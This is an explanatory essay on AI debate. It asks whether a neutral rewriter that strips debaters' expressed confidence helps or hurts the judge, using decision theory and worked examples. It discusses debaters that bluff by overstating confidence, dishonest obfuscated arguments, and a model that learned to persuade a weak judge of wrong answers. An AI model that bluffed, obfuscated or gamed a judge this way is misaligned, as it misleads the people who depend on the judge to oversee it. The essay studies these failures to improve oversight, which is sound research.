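# Whether Removing Expressed Confidence from AI Debate Discards Useful Information

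## AI debate, neutral rewriting and the dispute over confidence

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two models, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge decides which answer is right, and the debater who argued for it receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly.

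Debaters express confidence in their claims through words, numbers or tone. Because judges respond to tone as well as argument, one proposal has a third, trusted model restate both sides in the same neutral style before the judge reads them. Depending on how that model rewrites the text, it may remove the expressed confidence along with the tone. It is not obvious whether this would help or hurt the judge.

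### The debate game

Debate addresses the old problem of how to pay an expert whose work the payer cannot check. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments they ran at OpenAI in 2019, gives the example of hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. This rewards lazy and incorrect answers that look good. Training a model on human ratings creates the same problem, which gets worse as the model comes to know more than the rater.

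Debate brings in a second expert whose pay depends on beating the first. In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and what one gains the other loses.

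Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge pick the winner by this rule: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their running example about where to go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed everything that bears on the choice, but only has to assess the consideration that matters most, which the debaters have a strong incentive to find. The debate is for training, and afterwards a user can take the model's answer at step 2 and skip the rest.

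AI debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and they tested it on images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

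Results with real language came later and are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single model advised them by arguing for one answer. Model judges improved much less reliably. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

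Training on debates has also begun to work, at least in mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to win the approval of a weaker judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right. When a critic argued against the model, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

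### Why put a rewriter before the judge

A judge who cannot check the answer may rely on how the argument reads. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about detective stories with known culprits, then altered one side to exploit a familiar bias in human judgement: favouring jargon, favouring length, overlooking fallacies, or sticking with whatever comes first. Across 369 participants, the alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

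That figure is an average over the four tricks, and none of the individual effects was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six model judges, so they tested manipulations chosen because they seemed likely to work. But a debater in training would choose its manipulations for the same reason, so the selection is less of a weakness here than it would be elsewhere.

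*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that model judges favour particular formatting, strongly enough in several models that the bias may outweigh real differences in quality when two answers are close. It recommends either normalising the formatting before judging or telling the judge to disregard it.

Researchers have tried restricting the debaters instead. Barnes and colleagues found that a dishonest debater in free-text debates could dodge questions and draw attention away from weaknesses in its case, so they switched to structured formats with strict character limits. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer because a critic without a limit won almost every debate by writing at length. The limit prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors with enough nuance, and they call for less restrictive ways to balance the debate.

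One candidate is a rewriter, a trusted model that restates both sides in one plain style after the debaters have written as they like. It should keep the claims, the reasons and evidence for them, and the replies to the other side, but remove jargon, padding, bold type, flattery and abuse. It cannot catch every flaw. A fallacy, for instance, is part of the argument, so a faithful rewriter has to leave it in for the opponent to attack.

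The closest thing to a real test of neutral rewriting comes from outside debate. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) studied AI systems that decide what remedy a consumer complaint deserves, and found small but reliable differences depending on whether the writing style suggested an educated or a well-off complainant. Rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style cut these gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions by 94% for education and 87% for socioeconomic status, with almost no loss of sensitivity to the facts. In a second system the same rewriting reversed two of the gaps, and it did not make decisions on individual complaints more stable. Complainants also differ from debaters trained over thousands of rounds, because they have not had that practice in learning what gets past the system.

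Priest told the rewriter to preserve every fact, claim and request, including its strength and certainty. These instructions allow the rewriter to change the style but not the confidence, though a model may not fully follow them. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models rewriting personal narratives pushed them towards a common style, and an explicit instruction to retain the author's voice only partly reduced the effect. An author's voice is different from a debater's confidence, so this finding only suggests that a rewriter in a debate might also remove more than its instructions allow.

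### Flattening

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a bridge design is safe, and one writes, "I am fairly sure the load figure is wrong, though I could not check the second table." The rewriter returns, "The load figure is wrong."

This is an example of flattening, which is rewriting that makes all claims sound equally sure, whatever confidence the debater expressed. The rewrite keeps the claim about the load figure but removes "fairly sure" and the remark about the second table. The debater had used that remark to tell the judge where the argument might fail, so removing it changed more than the tone.

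The rewriter would have returned the same sentence, "The load figure is wrong", if the debater had written "The load figure is clearly and inexcusably wrong". Flattening removes both hedges, which lower the stated certainty of a claim, and boosters, which raise it. The bare assertion that remains is not neutral about confidence, because most readers take it as something the writer will stand behind. The cautious debater therefore sounds surer than it was. If the second table then turns out to support the load figure, that debater looks plainly refuted on a point it had marked as uncertain.

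A neutral style does not require removing statements of confidence. "The load figure is probably wrong; the debater did not check the second table" is just as plain as a version without them, and it keeps everything the debater said about its own certainty.

### Calibration and discrimination

How much information the judge loses when confidence is removed depends on how well calibrated the confidence was and how well it discriminated. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Confidence is calibrated if claims held with confidence *p* are correct with frequency *p*. It discriminates if it separates correct claims from incorrect ones. Confidence can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

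Suppose a debater makes 100 claims over many debates, and 70 are true. It expresses 90% confidence in fifty of the claims, and 45 of those are true. It expresses 50% confidence in the other fifty, and 25 of those are true. These confidence levels are accurate, and they are useful to a judge who has time to check only fifty claims. The judge should check the claims at 50%, because they include 25 of the 30 false ones.

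A debater with the same record could instead assign 70% confidence to every claim. It would be perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its claims are true, but its confidence would not help the judge decide which claims to trust. Fifty checks would turn up about 15 falsehoods, as many as the judge would expect from checking claims at random.

A debater can also be badly calibrated and still separate its true claims from its false ones perfectly. For example, it might assign 99% confidence to its 70 true claims and 90% to its 30 false ones. A judge who took the numbers at face value would accept every false claim, but a judge who had studied the debater's record could learn to read "90%" as "false". Elahi and colleagues apply a milder version of this correction when they adjust each model's raw confidence using a small set of questions with known answers. No such correction can help the debater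 that says 70% for every claim, because it gives true and false claims the same number.

Flattening puts every debater in that last position, because all claims look equally sure and discrimination falls to zero. The judge also loses the honest 70% and sees only assertions that read as near-certain.

### The two positions

On one view, a debater's confidence is evidence that the judge needs, because debaters can see things that the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate between models not trained for it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On this view, expressed confidence is the most direct report of that advantage, and without it the judge has to work out the strength of each claim from scratch, which it could not do in the first place.

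Some sound arguments also fail without expressed confidence. In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's points. This rule suits arguments in which every step must hold, but not arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence. Suppose three independent tests each point to the right answer 70% of the time, all three favour answer A over answer B, and nothing else favours either. The chance that A is right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. A debater can make a good, honest case for A by reporting each test as 70% reliable. If neutral rewriting turns each report into "this test shows that A is right", the opponent can refute each point by noting that such tests fail 30% of the time.

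Irving and colleagues suggested requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated that confidence. They add that humans often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that the idea needs experiments. They also want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified. A rewriter that puts every claim in the same neutral tone would delete the confidence levels and much of the admission of ignorance.

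The opposing view accepts all this for an honest adviser but denies that a debater is one. A debater earns its reward only when the judge sides with it. If sounding surer wins even slightly more debates, training will push debaters to sound surer about both their false and their true claims, until the judge can no longer distinguish them by their wording. This is bluffing, or expressing more confidence than one has in order to win, and the rules penalise it only if the opponent can expose it. The argument concerns how the reward will change debaters, and does not require them to be dishonest today. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained did drift towards emphatic language when they had more words to use.

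On this view, a rewriter that faithfully preserves certainty could make matters worse, because it would restate a bluffer's certainty in the sober voice of a trusted model. A judge might discount "clearly and inexcusably wrong" as bluster but take "The debater is almost certain that the figure is wrong" more seriously. It would therefore be better to remove expressed confidence altogether and let the judge decide based on the evidence and the arguments that withstand the opponent's rebuttal.

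No known experiment settles the matter directly by running the same adversarial debates with the debaters' expressed confidence kept in one version and neutralised in the other. Studies in related settings offer evidence on three narrower questions, and keeping confidence in the debaters' prose helps only if the answer to each is yes. The first is whether the claims a debater states more firmly are more often correct. The second is whether judges, either people or weaker models, can use that confidence rather than simply siding with whoever sounds surer. The third is whether the confidence remains informative after debaters have learned in training what wins.

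## What counts as expressed confidence

A rewriter has to recognise a debater's confidence before keeping or removing it, but many of the words that express confidence also have other uses. "Probably" usually shows how sure the writer is, while "a 30% chance" may be a fact about the world and "in most cases" limits a claim's scope. A careless rewriter may treat all three alike because they all make a sentence more cautious.

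One way to tell a claim from rhetoric is to ask whether the opponent could show the words to be false. Removing a claim changes the debater's case, but a rewriter can drop words that make no claim relevant to the question.

### Six kinds of wording

Suppose a debater writes that the bridge has a 30% chance of failing in a severe flood. The probability is itself the claim, and the debater may be quite certain of it after counting how often similar bridges failed. Removing the number would turn the sentence into "the bridge will fail" or "the bridge will not fail", neither of which the debater asserted. The 30% is not rhetoric, because the opponent can challenge it with a better count.

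When a debater says "I am 70% sure that the load figure is wrong", the number describes the debater's confidence. Removing it leaves the claim about the load figure unchanged, but asserting a claim also invites the judge to rely on it, and a debater that gives 70% invites less reliance than one that gives no number. The 70% can also be false, if the debater is really only 55% sure. An opponent can rarely show this within a single debate, which makes bluffing possible.

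Some rewriting instructions assume that this kind of confidence can be changed without changing the claims themselves. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which concerns language models as peer reviewers, includes a prompt for making a scientific text sound more confident by using fewer hedges, without altering the strength, scope or evidential basis of any claim. That may be possible when readers can weigh the evidence on the page for themselves. But a debater's 70% may rest on knowledge that the judge does not have, in which case the number is the judge's only sign of that knowledge.

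Limits on scope are easier to classify. "The design is safe if the second table is right" is a conditional claim, and "the design is safe in most cases" allows exceptions. A rewriter that shortens either to "the design is safe" lets the opponent win with a single exception that the debater had already allowed for. Vague limits deserve less protection because they may only make a claim harder to fault, without telling the reader where it holds, as a named limit does. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models revise scientific paragraphs, distinguishes limitations that appear in the source from generic restrictions to "the evaluated settings" that do not name the settings.

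"I could not check the second table" is an admission of ignorance. Deleting it removes an assertion about what the debater did. It differs from low confidence, because a debater might be 90% sure that the design is safe without having seen the table. "I may be mistaken", by contrast, applies equally to everything the debater writes and gives the judge little information.

Emphasis can carry content too. A debater who says "Everything depends on the second table" is claiming that one point decides the matter, and the opponent can refute this by showing that the design is unsafe whatever the table contains. If the judge is looking for the most useful true statement, as Irving and colleagues suggested, this may be the most important sentence in the debate, and a rewriter that gives ten points equal weight would make it easy to miss.

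Debaters can also show emphasis through their moves. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used in 2019, each debater either conceded or challenged every objection, and the next round dealt with one of the challenged objections. Under the later rules in *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a debater had to give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate went next. A debater that gives up score to pursue the second table has marked it as important in a way that no rewriter can remove.

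That leaves emotive or assertive tone, as in "the load figure is inexcusably wrong". This is the clearest case of rhetoric, because "inexcusably" adds only an accusation of negligence, which the debate is not about. Even so, style and content are hard to separate completely. When Liu and colleagues wrote their manipulated debates, they gave the models a content plan, which fixed the arguments and evidence, and a style plan, which fixed how to express them. Two of the four manipulations also required changes to the content plan. Longer arguments needed an extra supporting reason, and the attempt to exploit first impressions changed where information appeared.

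### Three ways to flatten

A rewriter can make all claims sound equally sure by stating everything flatly, by hedging everything equally, or by deleting every word that marks confidence and tidying up the grammar. These produce different texts:

| The debater wrote | Stated flatly | Hedged equally | Markers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The load figure is probably wrong. | The load figure is wrong. | The load figure may be wrong. | The load figure is wrong. |
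| I recomputed the load figure and it is certainly wrong. | I recomputed the load figure and it is wrong. | I recomputed the load figure and it may be wrong. | I recomputed the load figure and it is wrong. |
| The load figure is not clearly wrong. | The load figure is right. | The load figure may be right. | The load figure is not wrong. |
| It is unlikely that the bridge will fail. | The bridge will not fail. | The bridge may not fail. | The bridge will fail. |

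Removing a cautious debater's hedges commits it to stronger claims than it made, and some debate formats would make this worse. Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of its opponent and quote the answers as evidence of inconsistency. If the rewriter has changed "probably wrong" to "wrong", and the copy truthfully answers that it is about 70% sure, the judge will see a contradiction that the rewriter created.

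Models tend to make claims sound more certain even when their task is to preserve meaning. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed how certain the sentence sounded. Across scientific and medical rewriting, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. For example, one radiology report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

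Adding an instruction to preserve certainty to two other safeguards roughly balanced overstatement and understatement, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed how certain the claims sounded. Larger models were not consistently better. The rates are approximate because Belem and colleagues used another model to compare the texts, and human readers agreed only loosely with one another on the same kind of comparison. But a rewriter that overstates one debater's claims and understates the other's is not neutral, even if its errors balance out on average.

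Hedging every claim equally does the opposite damage. The debater that recomputed the load figure and was certain of the result now seems to doubt its own arithmetic, and its best point looks no stronger than its worst. Liao and colleagues found that recent GPT models make this kind of change when asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra went furthest, retracting at least one of the authors' claims in about 40% of the paragraphs analysing results.

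Many of those retractions were justified. Two PhD students checked a set of GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected claims or explanations that the authors had overstated. The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60 of them, from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. In a debate, though, a rewriter shouldn't make even justified corrections, because finding overstatements is the opponent's job and doing it helps one side. None of the twelve models added unsupported qualifications when told only to polish the paragraph, but the three that Liao and colleagues asked for a scientifically accurate version did. A rewriter should therefore be asked to edit only the style, not to improve the argument.

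Deletion can reverse a claim, as the last row of the table shows, so lists of words to delete are risky, even though deletion looks the most neutral of the three because the rewriter adds no opinion. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used such lists only to count hedges and boosters. Even then, it had to ignore any marker within three words after a negation, so that "not clearly" would not count as a sign of confidence.

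Some hedges also contain the sentence's main verb. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model extract hedges that would fit into any sentence. The prompt's examples include "I think" and "perhaps", but also "is what comes to mind", taken from "1964 is what comes to mind". If a rewriter deletes that hedge, only "1964" remains, and the judge will read it as an answer.

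In practice, deletion may also remove more hedges than assertions. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after the spread of language models. Hedging words became 22.8% less frequent, while the frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if language models were removing hedges and leaving assertions alone, but the comparison cannot show that they caused the drop.

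### When the uncertainty is the argument

In some debates, the honest side's whole reply is that it doesn't know. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can prove that such a number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048, but that there was no public evidence of it.

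The debaters disagree about whether the number has smaller prime factors. The honest debater answers yes, based on one of the quick tests. It supports the test with a two-step proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater answers no, picks some number X, and offers two steps of its own:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

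Any number that has smaller factors has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the two steps together would prove the dishonest answer. (Barnes and Christiano state the second step without the upper limit, but the example needs it. One of the two primes lies above the square root and the other below it, so without the limit the honest debater could always name a false step.)

The honest debater knows that one of the steps is false but cannot tell which. If it could tell for every X, it could factor the number by halving the range that contains the smaller prime about a thousand times. The best it can do is reply that at least one step is wrong and that it does not know which.

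Neither way of flattening this reply preserves its meaning. Stated flatly, it becomes either "both steps are wrong", which is false, or a guess about which one is wrong. Hedged equally, it becomes "step 1 may be wrong and step 2 may be wrong", which allows both to be right, a possibility the honest debater has ruled out. A judge who took this to mean that each step independently has a 50% chance of being wrong would calculate a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both are right, when the honest debater puts it at zero.

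Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with numerical answers and solved it by making the second probability conditional on the first. The honest debater reports that step 1 is 50% likely to be true, and that step 2 is 0% likely to be true if step 1 is true. Deleting only "I do not know which" does less harm, but the judge may then mistake the debater's failure to name the faulty step for evasion.

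However, faithful rewriting does not settle the debate, because the dishonest debater can use the same words and reply that one of the two steps in the honest proof is wrong, but that it does not know which. Under the 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues, the judge had to assume an argument was correct unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. This rule protects honest and dishonest proofs equally from objections that don't identify a flaw.

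Barnes and Christiano call the dishonest case an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are flawed, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false. Splitting each step in a similar way gives four steps, and ten rounds of splitting give 1,024, of which still only one is false.

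The honest debater can only say that each of those steps is about 99.9% likely to be right, while the dishonest debater insists that each one is right. A rewriter that states every claim without qualification would turn both statements into "this step is right". The honest debater would then appear to concede every step of an argument whose conclusion it rejects.

If the debaters' probabilities are left in, the judge sees a long argument and two estimates of the chance that it contains a flaw, one low enough to trust the argument and one too high. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because every step in the honest argument is right and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. In two partly worked-out honest arguments about physics, the largest disagreement over a single step was roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.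 Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to ask of a judge. They wrote rules that score debaters on the accuracy of their probabilities, but did not find a fix for obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and Christiano do not think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find one is good evidence that the proof is sound. Failing to find a mistake in the dishonest argument is little evidence that it is sound. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to tell apart, although they had not systematically tested whether other experts could distinguish them. The explanation about RSA-2048 is about uncertainty, but it gives the judge a reason to believe one debater over another who uses the same words. A rewriter that removed it as mere reassurance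 would remove the only difference between the two debaters.

More recent rules let the opponent object to a fragile argument without finding the flaw. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), one debater breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other can win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them. Suppose that a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it, and a debater reports that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent that checks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a misdescribed one. If the debater instead reports that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the result, so the opponent can object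 without finding one.

Such rules need the exact quantities. A rewriter that turned both "two-thirds" and "50 of 99" into "the literature supports the claim" would hide which argument was fragile. The guarantee also has a drawback. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which presents an earlier protocol for the same class of problems, acknowledges that the protocol rejects some true claims because every workable argument for them is fragile and the protocol cannot tell these arguments from false ones.

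### Wording that is partly evidence and partly tone

Some phrases are both assertion and rhetoric. "The evidence is overwhelming" asserts that the evidence as a whole strongly favours one answer, which the opponent can contest by producing evidence on the other side. It also pressures the judge to stop looking. "The evidence strongly favours this answer" keeps most of the assertion with less of the pressure, but it is slightly weaker, and the debater may have meant the stronger claim.

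"Clearly" is similar. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* classes "clearly" and "obviously" as evidential emphasis, separate from adverbs of certainty such as "definitely". A debater who says "the load figure is definitely wrong" is reporting how sure they are, whereas "the load figure is clearly wrong" can mean that anyone who looks will see the error. The most important point in the dispute over RSA-2048 was how easy an error would be to find. Elsewhere, "clearly" is often just bluster, and a reader can't tell from the word alone which use is meant.

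Replacing a vague hedge with a number is no safer. People differ substantially in how much uncertainty they read into the same hedge, according to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025). A rewriter that turns "likely" into "70%" therefore attributes to the debater a figure it never gave. It would be better to keep the debater's own word or ask the debater for a number.

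Whoever writes the rewriter's instructions must decide how it should handle ambiguous mixed phrases. If the rewriter keeps them, debaters in training have a reason to phrase their boosters as claims about evidence, writing "the evidence is overwhelming" instead of "I am certain". If it removes them, an honest debater loses real claims about how strong its case is. If it keeps them only when the evidence justifies them, it has to weigh the evidence, which is the judge's task.

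A narrower rule would keep a mixed phrase only when the debater ties it to something the judge or the opponent can check. "The evidence is overwhelming: all seven load tests failed" could become "All seven load tests failed, and the debater considers this decisive." The rewriter would have to check whether the debater gave a reason, but not whether the reason was good.

This rule would still disadvantage an honest debater whose confidence comes from experience. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Such an expert's only evidence might be a long record of being right about similar questions, and the rule would remove the expert's confidence along with the bluffer's.

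## When removing confidence loses information

An expert's unexplained confidence is worth keeping only if it leads the judge to better verdicts. Two results in decision theory show that seeing this confidence cannot make an ideal judge's verdicts worse on average, provided the debaters would write the same text whether or not it was removed. Anyone who wants to remove it therefore has to argue that real judges are not ideal or that removing it changes what debaters write.

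### The case for keeping confidence

The argument has four premises:

1. The judge can read the debaters' confidence at no cost.
2. The judge is an ideal reasoner, who revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then picks the verdict with the highest expected payoff.
3. The debaters would write the same text whether or not the judge saw their confidence.
4. The rewriter works only from that text and adds no knowledge of its own.

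If all four hold, the judge can expect to do at least as well with the original text as with a flattened one.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a key step in 1967. As Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, restates it, free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision. Let *e* stand for what the evidence might turn out to be, *v* for a verdict, and U(*v* | *e*) for the expected payoff of that verdict given that evidence. Then

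Σₑ P(*e*) · maxᵥ U(*v* | *e*) ≥ maxᵥ Σₑ P(*e*) · U(*v* | *e*)

On the left, the judge sees the evidence and picks the best verdict for each case, while on the right it picks one verdict for all cases. The left side is at least as large because an informed judge can always ignore the evidence and give the same verdict throughout.

The theorem applies even when the evidence is untrustworthy. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow imagine someone who can hear a free tip before betting on a horse. The tipster may be unreliable, but as long as the listener has some opinion about how unreliable, they can give the tip the weight it deserves, which may be none. A particular tip can still mislead them, because the theorem is only about what to expect on average.

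Good's theorem compares having evidence with having none, so it doesn't directly cover a flattened debate, which still contains the arguments. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compares two sources of evidence about the same question. It shows that if someone can produce one source by processing the other, without knowing the answer, the processed source is no more useful than the original for any decision. Flattening is this kind of processing, so a judge who did better with flattened text could flatten the original for itself.

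The fourth premise matters here because a trusted model that checked the claims and deleted only unjustified confidence would add evidence of its own, which might well help the judge. But any benefit would come from the check, and the model could report its findings without deleting anything.

### What a real loss requires

So far this shows only that an ideal judge cannot gain from flattening. The judge loses only if the confidence carries information about the truth that the rest of the text does not. Suppose a debater is certain of a figure exactly when it has recomputed that figure, and the rewriter keeps "I recomputed the load figure". Deleting "certainly" then loses no information, because the judge can infer the debater's certainty from what remains. But if the confidence comes from long experience with similar questions, the rest of the text may not reflect it, and deleting it can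 lose information.

The confidence must also sometimes change the verdict. A judge that would accept a claim at either 75% or 95% confidence gains nothing from learning which it is, unless it has another choice to make, such as which claims to check.

Blackwell's paper also includes the converse result for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a claim is true or false. If the flattened text is as useful as the original for every possible decision, then the original signal can be generated from the flattened one without knowing the answer. Where that is impossible, flattening makes the judge strictly worse off at some stakes, though these may not be the stakes of a particular debate.

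### An example with and without bluffers

Here is an example with invented numbers. A judge must accept or reject claims that it cannot assess from the arguments, and 70% of them are true. An honest debater marks each claim "sure" or "unsure". It marks a true claim "sure" with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3. For every 100 claims, the judge sees:

| Honest debaters | True | False | Share true |
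|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 56 | 9 | 86% |
| "Unsure" | 14 | 21 | 40% |

Without the confidence marks, the judge does best by accepting every claim, and is right 70% of the time. With them, it accepts the "sure" claims and rejects the "unsure" ones. It then judges 77 of 100 claims correctly, accepting 56 true ones and rejecting 21 false ones. Those 21 outnumber the 14 true claims it now wrongly rejects.

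The judge gains from the confidence marks only when they change a verdict. If 95% of the claims were true and the debater marked them in the same way, 84% of the "unsure" claims would still be true, so the judge should accept every claim with or without the marks.

Now go back to 70% and let half the debaters bluff by marking every claim "sure":

| Half the debaters bluff | True | False | Share true |
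|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 63 | 19.5 | 76% |
| "Unsure" | 7 | 10.5 | 40% |

The judge is now right about 63 + 10.5 = 73.5 claims in 100. Bluffing has halved the benefit of the marks but not made them harmful. In general, if a share *b* of the debaters bluff, the marks add 7 × (1 − *b*) percentage points to the judge's accuracy. The benefit reaches zero only when everyone bluffs, which makes the debate as uninformative about confidence as a flattened one.

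### Why hedges keep their meaning

The bluffers reduce the share of "sure" claims that are true from 86% to 76%. They never write "unsure", so every hedge comes from an honest debater, and "unsure" claims are still true 40% of the time. The judge's accuracy drops because the number of hedges falls from 35 to 17.5 per 100 claims.

American courts rely on a similar asymmetry. They normally exclude secondhand reports of what someone said out of court, but make an exception for statements that damage the speaker's own interests. In Williamson v. United States (1994), the US Supreme Court explained that even people who are "not especially honest" tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying. Following a model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that a biased political adviser can be useful to a leader because, when the adviser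 recommends something against their known leanings, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

This reasoning applies only to hedges that hurt the debater. Saying "I may be mistaken" does the debater very little harm, and a debater might admit doubt about a side issue to gain trust on the main one. The Supreme Court saw the same danger in confessions, and held that the exception covers only the damaging remarks, not the self-serving ones around them.

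Hedging could do a lot of harm if debaters lost little by it. Suppose the bluffers in the example start marking a random fifth of their claims "unsure". An "unsure" claim is then true 51% of the time, so the judge should go back to accepting everything, and its accuracy returns to 70%. If it kept rejecting "unsure" claims, it would be right only 69.5% of the time. The bluffers have no reason to hedge while the judge rejects every claim they mark "unsure", but they might if the judge gave them credit for modesty.

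The asymmetry suggests a rewriter that removes boosters and keeps hedges. In the example, this would lose no information, because any claim not marked "unsure" must have been marked "sure". It would not stop the bluffing, though, because the judge would also treat a bluffer's unhedged claims as sure. The judge would still accept all of the bluffer's claims but only 65 in 100 of an honest debater's.

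Many claims in ordinary prose have neither a hedge nor a booster, so deleting "certainly" makes a debater's best claims indistinguishable from its routine ones. This loses useful information if the debaters are honest and the judge needs to be very sure before acting. The loss is smaller if many debaters bluff, because "certainly" is then weak evidence. Removing an honest debater's well-founded certainty but keeping its doubts also makes it look weaker than it is. A judge who knows the rewriting rule can allow for this, but otherwise may side with the debater that never hedged.

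Removing boosters is therefore easiest to defend where bluffing is common, and there is much less reason to remove hedges.

### If the judge misreads confidence

Real judges are not ideal. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that people may give biased messages too much weight or too little, and that it is still unclear how much language models do the same. These two errors have very different implications for flattening.

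A judge that underreacts to evidence moves only part of the way from its starting belief to the belief the evidence justifies. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that such a judge may miss opportunities, but on average it never does worse with the evidence than without it. If a judge overreacts, there is always some decision in which the evidence makes it do worse, and there is no limit to how much worse. Therefore, only overreaction can justify removing confidence altogether.

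The example did not show this harm because a judge who overrated "sure" would still have given the same verdicts. The harm appears when the stakes are higher. Suppose accepting a true claim gains 1 point, accepting a false one loses 4, and rejecting a claim scores nothing. The judge should now accept a claim only if it is more than 80% likely to be true. When all the debaters are honest, accepting the "sure" claims scores 56 − (4 × 9) = 20 points per 100 claims. When half of them bluff, a judge who still believes "sure" means 86% scores 63 − (4 × 19.5) = −15. Without the marks, a judge who knew that 70% of claims are true would reject everything and score zero, which is better. Flattening helps this judge whenever more than two-sevenths of the debaters bluff.

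But the judge also has to read the flattened text correctly. If it took every bare assertion as "sure", it would accept all 100 claims and score 70 − (4 × 30) = −50, far worse than before. So flattening helps a judge who is fooled by "certainly" but not by a flat statement, and such judges may exist. Telling a judge once that the rewriter has removed all signs of confidence is probably easier than keeping it informed about how many debaters are bluffing. But the judge needs that instruction, and a judge who can follow it might also be able to follow an instruction to discount boosters.

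A judge's average confidence can show whether it overreacts to debaters' marks. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that a sound reasoner should expect an advertisement to leave its estimate of a product unchanged on average, with some advertisements raising the estimate and others lowering it. Likewise, a judge should expect debaters' marks to leave its average confidence unchanged. If half the debaters bluff, a judge who reads "sure" as 86% and "unsure" as 40% will believe claims with an average confidence of 78%, although only 70% are true. Anyone running debates on questions with known answers could measure this gap and correct the judge.

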